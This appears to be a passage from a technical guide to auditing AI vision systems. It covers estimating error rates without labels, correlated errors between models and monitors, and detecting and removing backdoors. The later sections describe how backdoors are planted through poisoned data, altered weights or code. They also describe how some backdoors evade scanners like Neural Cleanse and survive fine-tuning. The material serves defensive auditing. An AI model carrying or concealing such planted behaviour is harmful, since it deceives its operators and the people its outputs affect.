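The three agreement rates give products of 0.72 for A and B, 0.63 for A and C, and 0.56 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the other leaves the square of A's q:

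0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

A's q is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy 95 per cent. The same steps give 90 per cent for B and 85 per cent for C. But −0.9 is also a square root of 0.81, and accuracies of 5, 10 and 15 per cent would fit equally well, so the auditor has to assume that the models do better than guessing. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a method by Jaffe and others that estimates accuracy from how the outputs of several models vary together. That method also assumes that the models' errors are independent and that the models do better than guessing.

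Shared errors make the models look more accurate than they are. Suppose all three are right on 90 per cent of images and any two are both wrong on 8 per cent. Each pair then agrees on 96 per cent, and the calculation puts each model's accuracy at 98 per cent. The estimated error rate is a fifth of the true one, and the agreement rates give no sign of the problem.

### Rare targets and the Dawid–Skene model

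When targets are rare, nearly all the images on which two models agree contain no target. The example camera from the first section flags 90 per cent of offenders and 5 per cent of everybody else, on a road where 1 per cent of drivers offend. Two independent models with those rates would agree on 90.4 per cent of vehicles. If both flagged only half as many offenders, they would still agree on 90.1 per cent.

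The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more suitable model in 1979, for doctors whose assessments of the same patients differed. It gives each rater a separate sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is the share of images without a target that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Let π be the prevalence, s a model's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. The probability that A and B flag an image and C does not is

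π × s_A × s_B × (1 − s_C) + (1 − π) × f_A × f_B × (1 − f_C).

The first term covers images with a target and the second covers images without one. Each of the eight possible patterns of answers has a similar formula. To fit them to the data, a computer starts with guesses for all the unknown rates and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates the probability that each image contains a target, given the three models' answers and the current rates.
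2. It recalculates the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities, using those probabilities in place of labels.

The rates eventually stop changing. Suppose that prevalence is 1 per cent, that A, B and C have sensitivities of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, and that each flags 5 per cent of clean vehicles. Four of the eight patterns would be:

| Flagged by | Vehicles per 100,000 | Offenders among them |
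|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 516 | 504 |
| A and B only | 451 | 216 |
| A only | 4,521 | 54 |
| None | 84,886 | 6 |

The shares of the three models' eight patterns add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to determine the seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), with none left over to test the assumptions. Two models provide only three numbers for five unknowns. A fourth model raises the total to 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and a poor fit could then reveal some kinds of dependence.

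The main assumption is that the models' errors are independent among images with the same true label. Shi and colleagues point out that this is false if some objects are persistently hard to detect. Suppose a tenth of offenders hold their phones so low that all the models score them like clean drivers. The Dawid–Skene model will then count them as clean drivers. A vision model that catches 90 per cent of the other offenders will appear to have a sensitivity of 90 per cent, although it catches less than 82 per cent of all offenders. The six missed offenders in the last row of the table are therefore a minimum, and the true number is higher if such a group exists.

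### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues found a way to use agreement between models without assuming that their errors are independent. Earlier researchers had plotted many models' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on familiar ones, and found that the points often lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This transformation converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Fitting the line requires labels for the shifted images. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, often follows almost the same line.

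An auditor first measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the old images and on the new ones, then fits a line through the results. Putting a network's known accuracy on the old images into the equation for this line gives its estimated accuracy on the new ones. For the CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the equation was

new = 0.870 × old − 0.239.

A network with 95 per cent accuracy on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.645. The equation turns this into 1.192, or 88 per cent. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 87 per cent.

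On datasets where the pattern held, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, or for iWildCam, photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The agreement line explained only 23 per cent of the variation in the tissue images and 42 per cent in the wildlife photographs, compared with 97 per cent or more on the six datasets where the method worked. An auditor can see this scatter without labels and reject the estimate, but the operator of an unattended system such as a wildlife camera is then left without an estimate they would want.

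*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later tested models built by lightly adapting one large pretrained model. For images, the researchers kept most of one such model, CLIP, fixed and trained many versions of its final layer. When the versions started from different random values, their agreement followed the accuracy line fairly well, and the accuracy estimates for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs were off by an average of 15 per cent of the true value. When the versions differed only in the order of their training images, or in which random tenth of the images they trained on, the error was 36 to 37 per cent. Those versions agreed too often on the corrupted photographs, which made the estimated accuracy too high.

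Agreement-on-the-line also estimates only accuracy, which reveals little about misses when offences are rare.

### Five monitors for a brain-scan model

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which checks individual results from a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, but its maker had not disclosed its architecture or training data. Fang and colleagues trained five neural networks of different designs to do the same task, using 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition. Each network analyses every new scan, and the software counts how many of the five agree with the product.

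They tried this on 2,919 scans from their own institution, Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed:

| Product's answer | All five monitors agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed, correct | 632 | 151 |
| Bleed, wrong | 21 | 39 |
| No bleed, correct | 847 | 697 |
| No bleed, wrong | 117 | 415 |

The product missed 532 bleeds, or 40 per cent. At least one monitor disagreed with it on 415 of these, but all five agreed with the other 117 misses. Five monitors with independent errors would all have agreed with only about 17 of the 532, even if each had missed half of all bleeds. The product and the monitors were wrong together mainly on very faint bleeds and on features that closely resembled bleeding. They agreed most on large bleeds, so the monitors were most useful for confirming the easy cases.

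When prevalence is low, following up disagreements means reading many scans for each missed bleed found. In 10,000 scans with a prevalence of 5 per cent, the same rates would produce about 200 misses. Radiologists would have to read about 4,300 scans to review every "no bleed" answer that at least one monitor disagreed with. They would find about 160 of the missed bleeds, but would not find about 45 others because every monitor had agreed with the "no bleed" answer.

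Fang and colleagues therefore recommended extra review of a "no bleed" answer only if all five monitors contradicted it. At 5 per cent prevalence, this improved the accuracy of those answers by 0.41 per cent and caused unnecessary reviews in 1.4 per cent of cases. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues concluded in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), that false alarms often outweigh the benefit for negative results at low prevalence. That conclusion depends on treating a missed bleed as no worse than an unnecessary review. Only about 2 per cent of the "no bleed" answers were wrong at that prevalence, so the rule caught roughly a fifth of the misses and caused three or four unnecessary reviews for each one it caught. Radiologists reviewing negative results at random would have to read nearly 50 to find one miss.

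The monitors worked better on the product's alarms. At 5 per cent prevalence, reviewing the reported bleeds that most of the monitors contradicted improved accuracy by 38 per cent, with unnecessary reviews in only 0.14 per cent of cases. A road-camera programme would gain less from this because people already check its alarms.

The monitors need labels for training but not for each new scan. They also depend on the mix of cases in the training data, where 41 per cent of scans showed bleeds. At 5 per cent prevalence, an ensemble of small networks trained on a twentieth of the scans detected the product's errors better than large networks trained on all of them. Fang and colleagues report that the monitors' performance differed by patients' sex, age and race.

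### Asking the same model twice

Running the audited model again is simpler than building five monitors, but the model repeats most of its errors. Shi and colleagues gave 260 computer screenshots to three vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction, and had each model return the point where a user should click. They compared each answer with a second answer to the same question, either from the same model or from the cheaper of the other two, both made by other companies. An alarm sounded if the two points were further apart than 1.5 per cent of the screenshot's longer side.

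| Model | Errors caught by a repeat call | Errors caught by the other model | Answers flagged (repeat / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% | 4% / 14% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% | 9% / 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% | 10% / 22% |

The repeat call caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors and the other model caught 14, partly because the other model disagreed more often in general. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the alarms so that each flagged about 7 per cent of GPT-6.1's answers, the other model caught 9 errors and the repeat call 6. With so few errors, this is weak evidence that the other model catches more when both flag the same share of answers, although the results for the other two models point in the same direction.

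A second model was much less useful for finding objects that the first had missed. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues had the models list every object in a picture. They ran GPT-6.1 three times and collected the objects it missed every time. A single run of another model found only 0.7 to 9 per cent of these objects in images of supermarket shelves, aerial photographs and crowded scenes, and 18 to 26 per cent on document pages. GPT-6.1 was the most sensitive of the three models, so the others found few of the objects it missed. An auditor looking for missed objects should therefore choose a second model at least as sensitive as the audited one, even if it is too slow to run at the roadside.

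Adding more models may not help if none of them can detect the target. Suppose that a discarded image contains a phone, that each of five models has at most a 1 per cent chance of reporting it whatever the others have reported, and that the phone does not otherwise affect their outputs. Shi and colleagues' proof implies that the phone makes any alarm based on those outputs at most 5 percentage points more likely to sound.

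Disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. On 600 further screenshots, a plain vote among the three models missed 12.3 per cent of the click targets, barely better than the 12.7 per cent missed by a vote among three runs of GPT-6.1. The miss rate fell to 9.3 per cent when one of the models scored the candidate points and compared them if they conflicted.

Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, used logical rules to settle conflicts between models. They first learned from the training data when each model was likely to be wrong. Their software then kept as many detections as possible while limiting contradictions, such as assigning one object to two classes. On 15 sets of simulated aerial images that included unfamiliar weather, its F1 score was on average 13.6 per cent higher than the best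 single model's. The rules cannot recover an object that every model missed.

### The 1986 experiment on independent programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In multi-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting system accepts the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their results differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions on huge numbers of cases and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed, so that no one would have to work out the correct answers.

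*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss their work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

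The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst gave a correct result in 99 per cent of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases, but they did so in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Separating the programmers geographically did not prevent shared failures. A program written in Virginia failed in 2,297 cases and one written in California failed in 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together in about two cases, but they did so in 325.

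Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The specification did not cause these mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. Both explanations could apply to vision models. A phone half-hidden by a steering wheel is hard to detect with any architecture, and developers who test their models on similar photographs will remove similar errors.

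The experiment used short programs that students wrote for a single task, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would probably do little to prevent correlated failures.

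Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. By the rule of three, an auditor would need three million labelled targets without a joint miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that two models both miss fewer than one target in a million.

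### How many independent models a group is worth

The error correlation, r, measures how strongly two models' errors coincide. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same images:

r = (e12 − e1 × e2) / √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2)).

If N models have the same error rate and an average correlation of r, their average error rate varies as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

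independent models. This is the same correction as the design effect for video frames from one clip. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7. The two models in the opening example, which each err on 5 per cent of images and err together on 4 per cent, have a correlation of 0.79 and count as 1.1.

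*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations in text models that judge which of two written responses is better. Ten judges, made from five models with two kinds of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three judges that were more accurate, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The same formula applies to vision models, but the numbers may differ.

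The effective number measures statistical evidence and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Hossain and colleagues also show that if a few judges share a weakness, majority decisions can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls.

Measuring the correlation between the models' errors requires some labelled images, which seeded cases can supply. Suppose an auditor stages 400 offences in front of a road camera and runs two models on the images, and each model misses 40. If the errors were independent, both models would miss about 4 of the same offences. If they both miss 24, the correlation is 0.56 and the two models count as 1.3 independent models. The auditor should calculate the correlation separately for images with and without a target. Otherwise, false alarms on ordinary traffic will largely determine the result, and the models could look independent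 while missing the same offences.

### Shared definitions and undetectable errors

Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same wrong information. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted the objects that one listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. One program read the source files directly, and another queried a database of more than two million facts. Both returned 932. After a later check of each object's history, Rovai put the number at 220.

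Both programs imported the same list of status codes meaning an object was gone, and they treated every other code as "in orbit". But one catalogue closes a spacecraft's record when it docks with another, and the code for this was not on the list. Gemini 8, which docked in orbit and later returned to Earth, therefore still appeared to be in space. The first correction reduced the count to 261, but it misread two other codes, and the project's existing checks did not reveal this either.

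Rovai then asked AI models that write code to produce an independent check of the original count. Of 75 attempts, 72 repeated the error. Of the 30 attempts whose instructions included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 still gave the wrong number. The case involves a single project and no images, but a perception pipeline can fail in the same way. If two models receive the same crop and it cuts off the driver's hands, both will miss the phone. If the people who labelled the two training sets misread the law in the same way, both models will learn that misreading.

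A consistency check on a single model has a similar weakness. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, studied vision-language models that read numbers from charts. A common test changes a chart's colours or style and checks that the answer stays the same. A model that always adds 5 to the true value will pass this test.

They propose changing the data behind the chart so that the correct answer changes by a known amount. Suppose the true value is 20 and the model answers 25. If the tester doubles the data, the model's answer should double to 50. Instead it answers 45, so the tester finds the error without a label. Doubling the data would not expose a model that always answers 10 per cent too high, because its answer would double as expected, from 22 to 44. Adding 10 to the data would expose that model, because its answer would rise from 22 to 33 instead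 of 32.

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that an edit fails to reveal a consistent error exactly when making the error and then the edit gives the same answer as making the edit and then the error. Changing the style does not change the correct answer, so it can never reveal a consistent error. Multiplying and adding, used together, reveal every error that scales the answer, shifts it, or does both. Confused labels are harder to find. If a model always mistakes category A for B and B for A, swapping those two labels will not expose the error. On 150 charts with six categories, moving every label along by one place flagged 66 wrong readings, while swapping two labels flagged 8.

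The Cumulative Consensus Score from the previous section has the same blind spot, because none of its edits should change the answer. A composited seed should change the answer from "no offence" to "offence", so it can expose such a model. However, the guarantees for charts only partly carry over, because they assume that the model makes the same error before and after the edit, and that the tester can redraw the picture from its data, which is impossible with a photograph of traffic.

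### Which kinds of diversity help

A second sensor is the only kind of diversity that can reveal a failed lens or a badly placed camera. In Cardiff, a second model would have received the same poor images from the replacement camera. An operator of the Victorian trailers could use a separate model for each of the two camera views, but both views would still share the infrared flash and the weather. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. None of the model comparisons above varied the sensor, so the case for separate sensors rests on this kind of reasoning.

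Training models on different data helps only if the data differ enough. In the CLIP experiment on images, training on different random tenths of one dataset left the models' errors too similar. Using a separate dataset, with images from other places and labels from people who interpreted the rules independently, should make the errors less similar, but the experiment did not test this.

Fang and colleagues' brain-scan study gives some support for using different architectures, since error detection generally improved as they increased the number of monitors from one to four or five. But they did not separate the effect of varying the architecture from the effect of adding networks, and all five networks had trained on the same scans.

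Evidence is mixed on whether models from different suppliers share fewer errors. In the screenshot tests, a model from another company caught more errors than a second call to the same model. But among Hossain and colleagues' text models, advanced judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Suppliers may use the same public data or the same pretrained model without telling their customers. Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the commercial product had been trained on the scans they used for their monitors. Two products from the same compromised source may even share a planted behaviour.

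The text judges differed most when their abilities differed, with a correlation of only 0.07 between an advanced judge and a smaller open one. But a weak model can have a low correlation just because it makes many errors of its own, and the weaker models paired with GPT-6.1 found very few of the objects it had missed. For an audit of misses, the more useful measure is the rescue rate, the share of the first model's misses that the second model catches. In the click tests, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 18 per cent of the first call's misses, Sonnet 5.5 caught 29 per cent and Gemini 3.8 caught 37 per cent, although Gemini was the least accurate of the three on its own. An operator can measure each candidate's rescue rate on the same seeded cases before choosing a second model.

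## Finding planted behaviours

Unlike an ordinary error, a planted behaviour is meant to stay hidden during tests, so whoever plants it chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to meet. Seeded cases therefore almost certainly do not contain the trigger, and a second model that catches many of the first model's misses on those cases may still share the planted behaviour.

An image classifier gives each picture one label, so the planted response is usually a wrong label. Object detectors can go wrong in more ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied detectors in which a trigger made objects vanish, gave them the wrong label or filled the picture with objects that did not exist (*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, 2026). Vanishing objects are the main danger for a camera that discards most of its images. Invented objects at least produce alarms,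 which a reviewer may see.

### How a planted behaviour gets in

The most extensive public research on this problem is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020. Research teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones and, later, repair the backdoored ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes three ways a backdoor can get into a model.

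Attackers most often plant behaviours through the training data. Someone who can add or relabel images can teach a model a false association, and may need very few images to do it. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with 0.005 per cent of the training data, or 50 images in a million. An ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car, can trigger the planted behaviour.

A supplier, or anyone else with access to the finished model, can also change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The third route is to change the code that defines how the model computes its answers. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on models that process both images and text. The added code did nothing until a certain word appeared in the text input, and services that reused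 the altered component inherited the behaviour.

Any of these changes can arrive in an update. A model that passed every test in January may be a different model in March.

### Why samples and seeds do not find it

Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of every 10 million frames. The chance that a random sample of 30,000 frames contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^30,000 = 0.3 per cent.

People would have to check about 30 million frames to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger. That is more than the number of vehicles whose images Victoria's cameras discarded in 27 months. If the attacker doesn't use the trigger until the day it is needed, no sample taken before then can contain it.

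Even if a sample happens to include an image that triggered the planted behaviour, the reviewer may not recognise it. They would see a driver with a phone and perhaps a small sticker on the windscreen, and would record an ordinary miss. Someone would have to compare the missed images with one another to connect the sticker to the misses, so the auditor should keep those images for as long as the law allows.

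Sampling makes it risky to use a trigger often. If people check 1 in 1,000 discarded images, someone who uses the trigger 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance that at least one of those images is checked.

### When a second model exposes it

A second model without the planted behaviour will probably flag the phone that the first model ignores, but someone still has to find that disagreement among the ordinary ones. If the second model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of Victoria's 26.8 million discarded images, it would produce about 1.3 million disagreements. Only two or three of them would involve a trigger that appears once in 10 million images. The comparison is much more useful once auditors suspect a particular trigger. For example, if police find the same odd sticker on several cars, an auditor can photograph it on other windscreens and run both models on the pictures.

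The comparison fails if both models have the same planted behaviour. Developers often start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into features, and train only the last part for their own task. In an attack called BadEncoder, several models built on one compromised encoder all carried the backdoor. A poisoned public dataset could have the same effect on models with different architectures.

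Low error correlation on ordinary images does not rule this out. Before relying on a second model, the operator should ask both suppliers which pretrained models, datasets and code libraries they used.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of waiting for a trigger, an auditor can search for one. Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, does this for image classifiers in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a label, t, and collects some clean images that belong to other labels.
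2. An optimiser looks for one small patch that makes the model give the label t to nearly all of them. The patch has a pattern, p, and a mask, m, which is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. For images x, the optimiser minimises

 average error of the model in answering t for (1 − m) × x + m × p, plus λ × the size of m,

 where λ determines how strongly it favours small patches.
3. The auditor repeats the search for every label.
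4. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model is suspect.

For example, if most labels of a road-sign classifier need a patch of about 300 pixels and "speed limit 80" needs only 20, someone may have planted a shortcut to that label. The method needs the model's weights, a set of clean images, a lot of computing time and many labels. A camera model that outputs only "offence" or "no offence" gives two patch sizes, and the auditor can't tell which is abnormal without comparing them with the patch sizes of clean models for the same task.

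Later methods of this kind did well in TrojAI. The table shows the best result for trigger reconstruction in each round that used images. AUROC measures how well a scanner's scores separate backdoored models from clean ones.

| Round | Task | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 |
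| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 |

About half the models in such tests are backdoored, but an operator would expect very few backdoored models in practice. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If 1 model in 1,000 on the market is backdoored, fewer than 1 in 100 of the models the scanner flags will be backdoored.

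Object detectors take longer to scan because each picture contains many boxes and each box could change to many labels. Older scanners needed about 50 hours for one detector, and the competition allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds with ODSCAN, which assumes that the trigger is a small patch that turns one kind of object into another. ODSCAN gave the correct result for about 94 per cent of 594 detectors.

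Those assumptions can also make ODSCAN fail. When Wang and colleagues tried it on triggers that affect the whole scene, it classified every model as clean. ODSCAN also searches for single-colour patches, but some of their triggers had a pattern such as a chessboard. Running the search for more than three times as long did not help.

False alarms arise because clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search can find patches that exploit them. In clean object detectors, such patches can work more than half the time. Reconstructions of real triggers are often imperfect and may work only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so the success rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Ex-Ray compares the features that a patch changes with those that normally distinguish the object's true class from the class the patch makes the model report. If they largely overlap, the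 patch probably exploits a natural shortcut. This comparison raised one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent. A natural shortcut is not evidence of sabotage, but an attacker could still exploit it.

### Scanning a detector without looking for a trigger

Wang and colleagues' own scanner, DistScan, works without a trigger or the model's weights. An object detector first proposes many possible objects, most with very low confidence, and then filters them. In a clean detector, each class appears among the proposals about as often as it did in the training data. Planting a behaviour changes these proportions, even on images without the trigger.

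The auditor runs the detector on some clean images, counts the proposals for each class and compares their shares, Q, with the shares in the training data, P. The measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all classes. Suppose the training data contained 60 per cent cars, 30 per cent people and 10 per cent bicycles. If the proposals are 58, 31 and 11 per cent, the divergence is about 0.0002. If they are 40, 30 and 30 per cent, it is about 0.036, and the detector is suspect.

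DistScan averaged 97 per cent accuracy on a pool of 288 models. This is a best case, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same models. Each test also included only 18 clean models, so even if a test produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. On 360 further models with other attacks and architectures, DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87.

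The result also depends on how the auditor prepares the images. For one type of detector, using whole photographs instead of cropped objects reduced accuracy from 96 to 68 per cent. The supplier has to provide the class counts and could falsify them. A camera that detects only phones and seatbelts has so few classes that their proportions may reveal little.

### Watching for triggers at run time

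A scan before deployment has to find a trigger that may never have been used, but a run-time check only has to detect the trigger when it appears in an incoming image. STRIP, an early run-time method, blends each incoming image with several others, which should change the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, something in the incoming image may be overriding everything else.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to detectors with a method called TRACE, which places the content of an image on different backgrounds and checks how much the detections change. Images with a trigger gave unusually consistent results, so TRACE treats such consistency as a warning, whereas the Cumulative Consensus Score gives consistent detections a higher score. TRACE needs no access to the model's internals and improved AUROC by 30 per cent over earlier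 defences.

Other checks use the model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for an image. In TrojAI, a team from the research institute SRI trained a separate network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to compare the activations for a new image with those for clean reference images. The network correctly sorted 81 per cent of images when given one reference image and 90 per cent when given 300. Its accuracy on a new model probably depends on how closely that model and its trigger resemble those used in training.

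Triggers are so rare that most rejected images are likely to be clean. If a check wrongly rejects 1 per cent of clean images and the trigger appears in one image in 10 million, reviewers will receive about 100,000 clean images for every one with a trigger. Requiring a second model to report an offence as well might reduce this to about 5,000, as long as that model wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean images, its mistakes are unrelated to the check's, and it doesn't share the planted behaviour.

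### Reading traces from the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The auditor calculates statistics of the weights and trains a classifier to tell known clean models from known backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues found that this method is fast and works best for small models with a good reference set. In large models, the trace of a backdoor is too faint compared with everything else the weights encode. Many of the programme's detectors were also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. An auditor would therefore want reference models trained in the same way as the suspect one, but the supplier may not disclose those settings.

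An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the audited model's and examine only what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this with small language models. The method scores how strongly the changes affect each word or word fragment, compared with a handful of clean models adapted from the same original. In all 14 ordinary cases, the highest-scoring fragment belonged to the trigger phrase. The method missed the trigger in two other cases, where the attacker knew about the score and trained the model to keep it low. In both cases the backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. The method does not carry over directly to image models, because images have no fixed vocabulary to rank.

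Backdoors in image models can evade scanners too. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid backdoors in the weights of three types of image classifier and tested them with Neural Cleanse and two of its successors. The scanners' average advantage was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing. On one set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and the changes to the weights reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. An operator would need the original model for comparison to notice that drop.

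Scanning weights cannot find a behaviour that is in the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes two ways to look for one: inspecting the graph of the model's computations, and searching for inputs that activate a hidden part of the graph. If the supplier says its model uses a standard published architecture, the auditor can take the simpler precaution of loading the weights into a trusted implementation of that architecture and discarding the supplier's code.

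### Altering images before the model receives them

An operator can also try to destroy a trigger without knowing whether one exists. Software blurs each image, adds noise or removes the finest detail before passing the image to the model. A TrojAI team from Boston University used blurring because many triggers consist of fine, sharp patterns. The method takes little computation and needs no access to the model's weights.

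Blurring the images does nothing against a trigger such as a red car or a gradual change in brightness across the picture. A sticker on a windscreen may also be as large as a phone, so a blur strong enough to remove the sticker would hide the phone too. The operator would have to measure sensitivity again with the blur applied.

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. This can protect a model without a backdoor against small changes that happen to cause errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* why it is weak against a deliberate backdoor. The attacker can make the model give the wrong answer for all the nearby images too, so the most common answer will still be wrong.

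### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes units that seem to serve the trigger, such as those rarely active on clean images. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean images in the hope that it will lose the planted association. SEAM, a more drastic method from TrojAI, first retrains the model on images with random labels until the model has forgotten both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with a small set of correct labels.

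TrojAI scored repairs of backdoored models by fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of the accuracy kept.

If a repair reduces a trigger's success from 95 to 19 per cent and the model's accuracy from 96 to 90 per cent, the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.94, or 0.75. But the trigger still works about once in five attempts.

An operator that cannot tell whether its model is backdoored has to consider what a repair does to a clean one. The SRI team compared pruning with its own two methods on street-sign classifiers. One rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activations they produce:

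| Treatment | Trigger still works | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning did more damage to clean models than to backdoored ones. Correcting activations worked much better, but the team had trained that method on similar classifiers with similar triggers.

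Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoors in some models but not in others. Earlier research on language models found that safety training could leave a backdoor in place, and that training against bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Repair also changes the model, so the operator has to repeat every accuracy measurement.

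### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Each of these defences relies on a trace that a backdoor leaves. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that leave no trace an auditor could find in a reasonable time.

In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input and change it slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There are two main results:

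| | Auditor can only submit inputs | Auditor has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network with random internal weights |
| Unproved assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| Guarantee | Auditor cannot find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Auditor cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor |

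In the first case, the altered input carries something like a digital signature, which the model can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Even an auditor who has seen some triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

In the second case, the attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which rests on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the other type, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the many coordinates.

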